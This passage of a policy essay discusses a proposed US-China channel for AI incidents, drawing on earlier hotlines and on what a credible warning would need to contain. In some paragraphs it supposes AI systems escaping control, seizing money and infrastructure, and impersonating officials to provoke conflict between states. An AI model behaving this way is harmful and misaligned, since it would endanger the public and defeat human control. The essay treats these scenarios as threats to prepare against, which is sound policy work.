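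The announcement left it unclear which incidents were serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A week after the summit, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described it as a system the United States would propose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a plan on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

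As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly reported using it. It may not yet exist in working form.

China and the United States already have other telephone links, one between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit also produced an agreement to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. But a link helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

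Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and have since used it dozens of times, according to an article on crisis hotlines in War on the Rocks. In 2013 they added a line for cyber incidents. The best-known use of that line was to make an accusation. In 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal written before the summit, argues that the older US–China communication lines lack the speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience that AI incidents require. Its examples include stolen model weights spreading out of control and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. An article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which China learns that a third country's AI system is accumulating money on stock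 markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China and the United States might then have only minutes to act together. In each of these cases, an ordinary diplomat answering the phone would have trouble judging whether the caller's account was plausible.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings, modeled on the two countries' talks about encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Based on this precedent, they argue that such talks last if they are regular, narrow in scope, and benefit both sides. Regular contact would also give each side a sense of how the other normally reports problems, which would make an unusual message easier to judge in a crisis.

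### What a message would have to contain

A denial alone, sent over the channel, would do little to correct a mistaken attribution. The message would have to include evidence the other side can check, such as the times and network addresses of the escaped system's activity or samples of its code. A warning is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the attack, because a state that had ordered the intrusion would rarely want to reveal it. A state that had lost control of a system would have a strong interest in sending such an early warning.

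Sharing such material could reveal how a government watches foreign networks or how a developer's most advanced model works, and the other side might use that information for espionage. Governments would find it easier to agree in advance on what to share than to argue about it during an attack. The channel also depends on the developers, since a government cannot warn anyone about an intrusion that the company responsible has not noticed, as in the Medicare case.

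Officials can take two other precautions without a rival's cooperation. They can keep "no state ordered this" on the list of explanations until the evidence rules it out, which was enough to prevent the strike in the worked example. They can also start with the steps that RAND's players considered right whoever was guilty, to give investigators more time. Keeping nuclear command networks separate from other networks would reduce the number of cases in which officials cannot wait for the investigation.

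An AI system trying to provoke a confrontation could attack the channels that states use to communicate with each other. Players in one of RAND's sessions pointed out that a rogue agent might have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and asked for secure ways to communicate. A system able to imitate an official's voice could send a false reassurance or a false threat. In-person meetings between embassy staff would be slower than a hotline, but much harder for such a system to fake.
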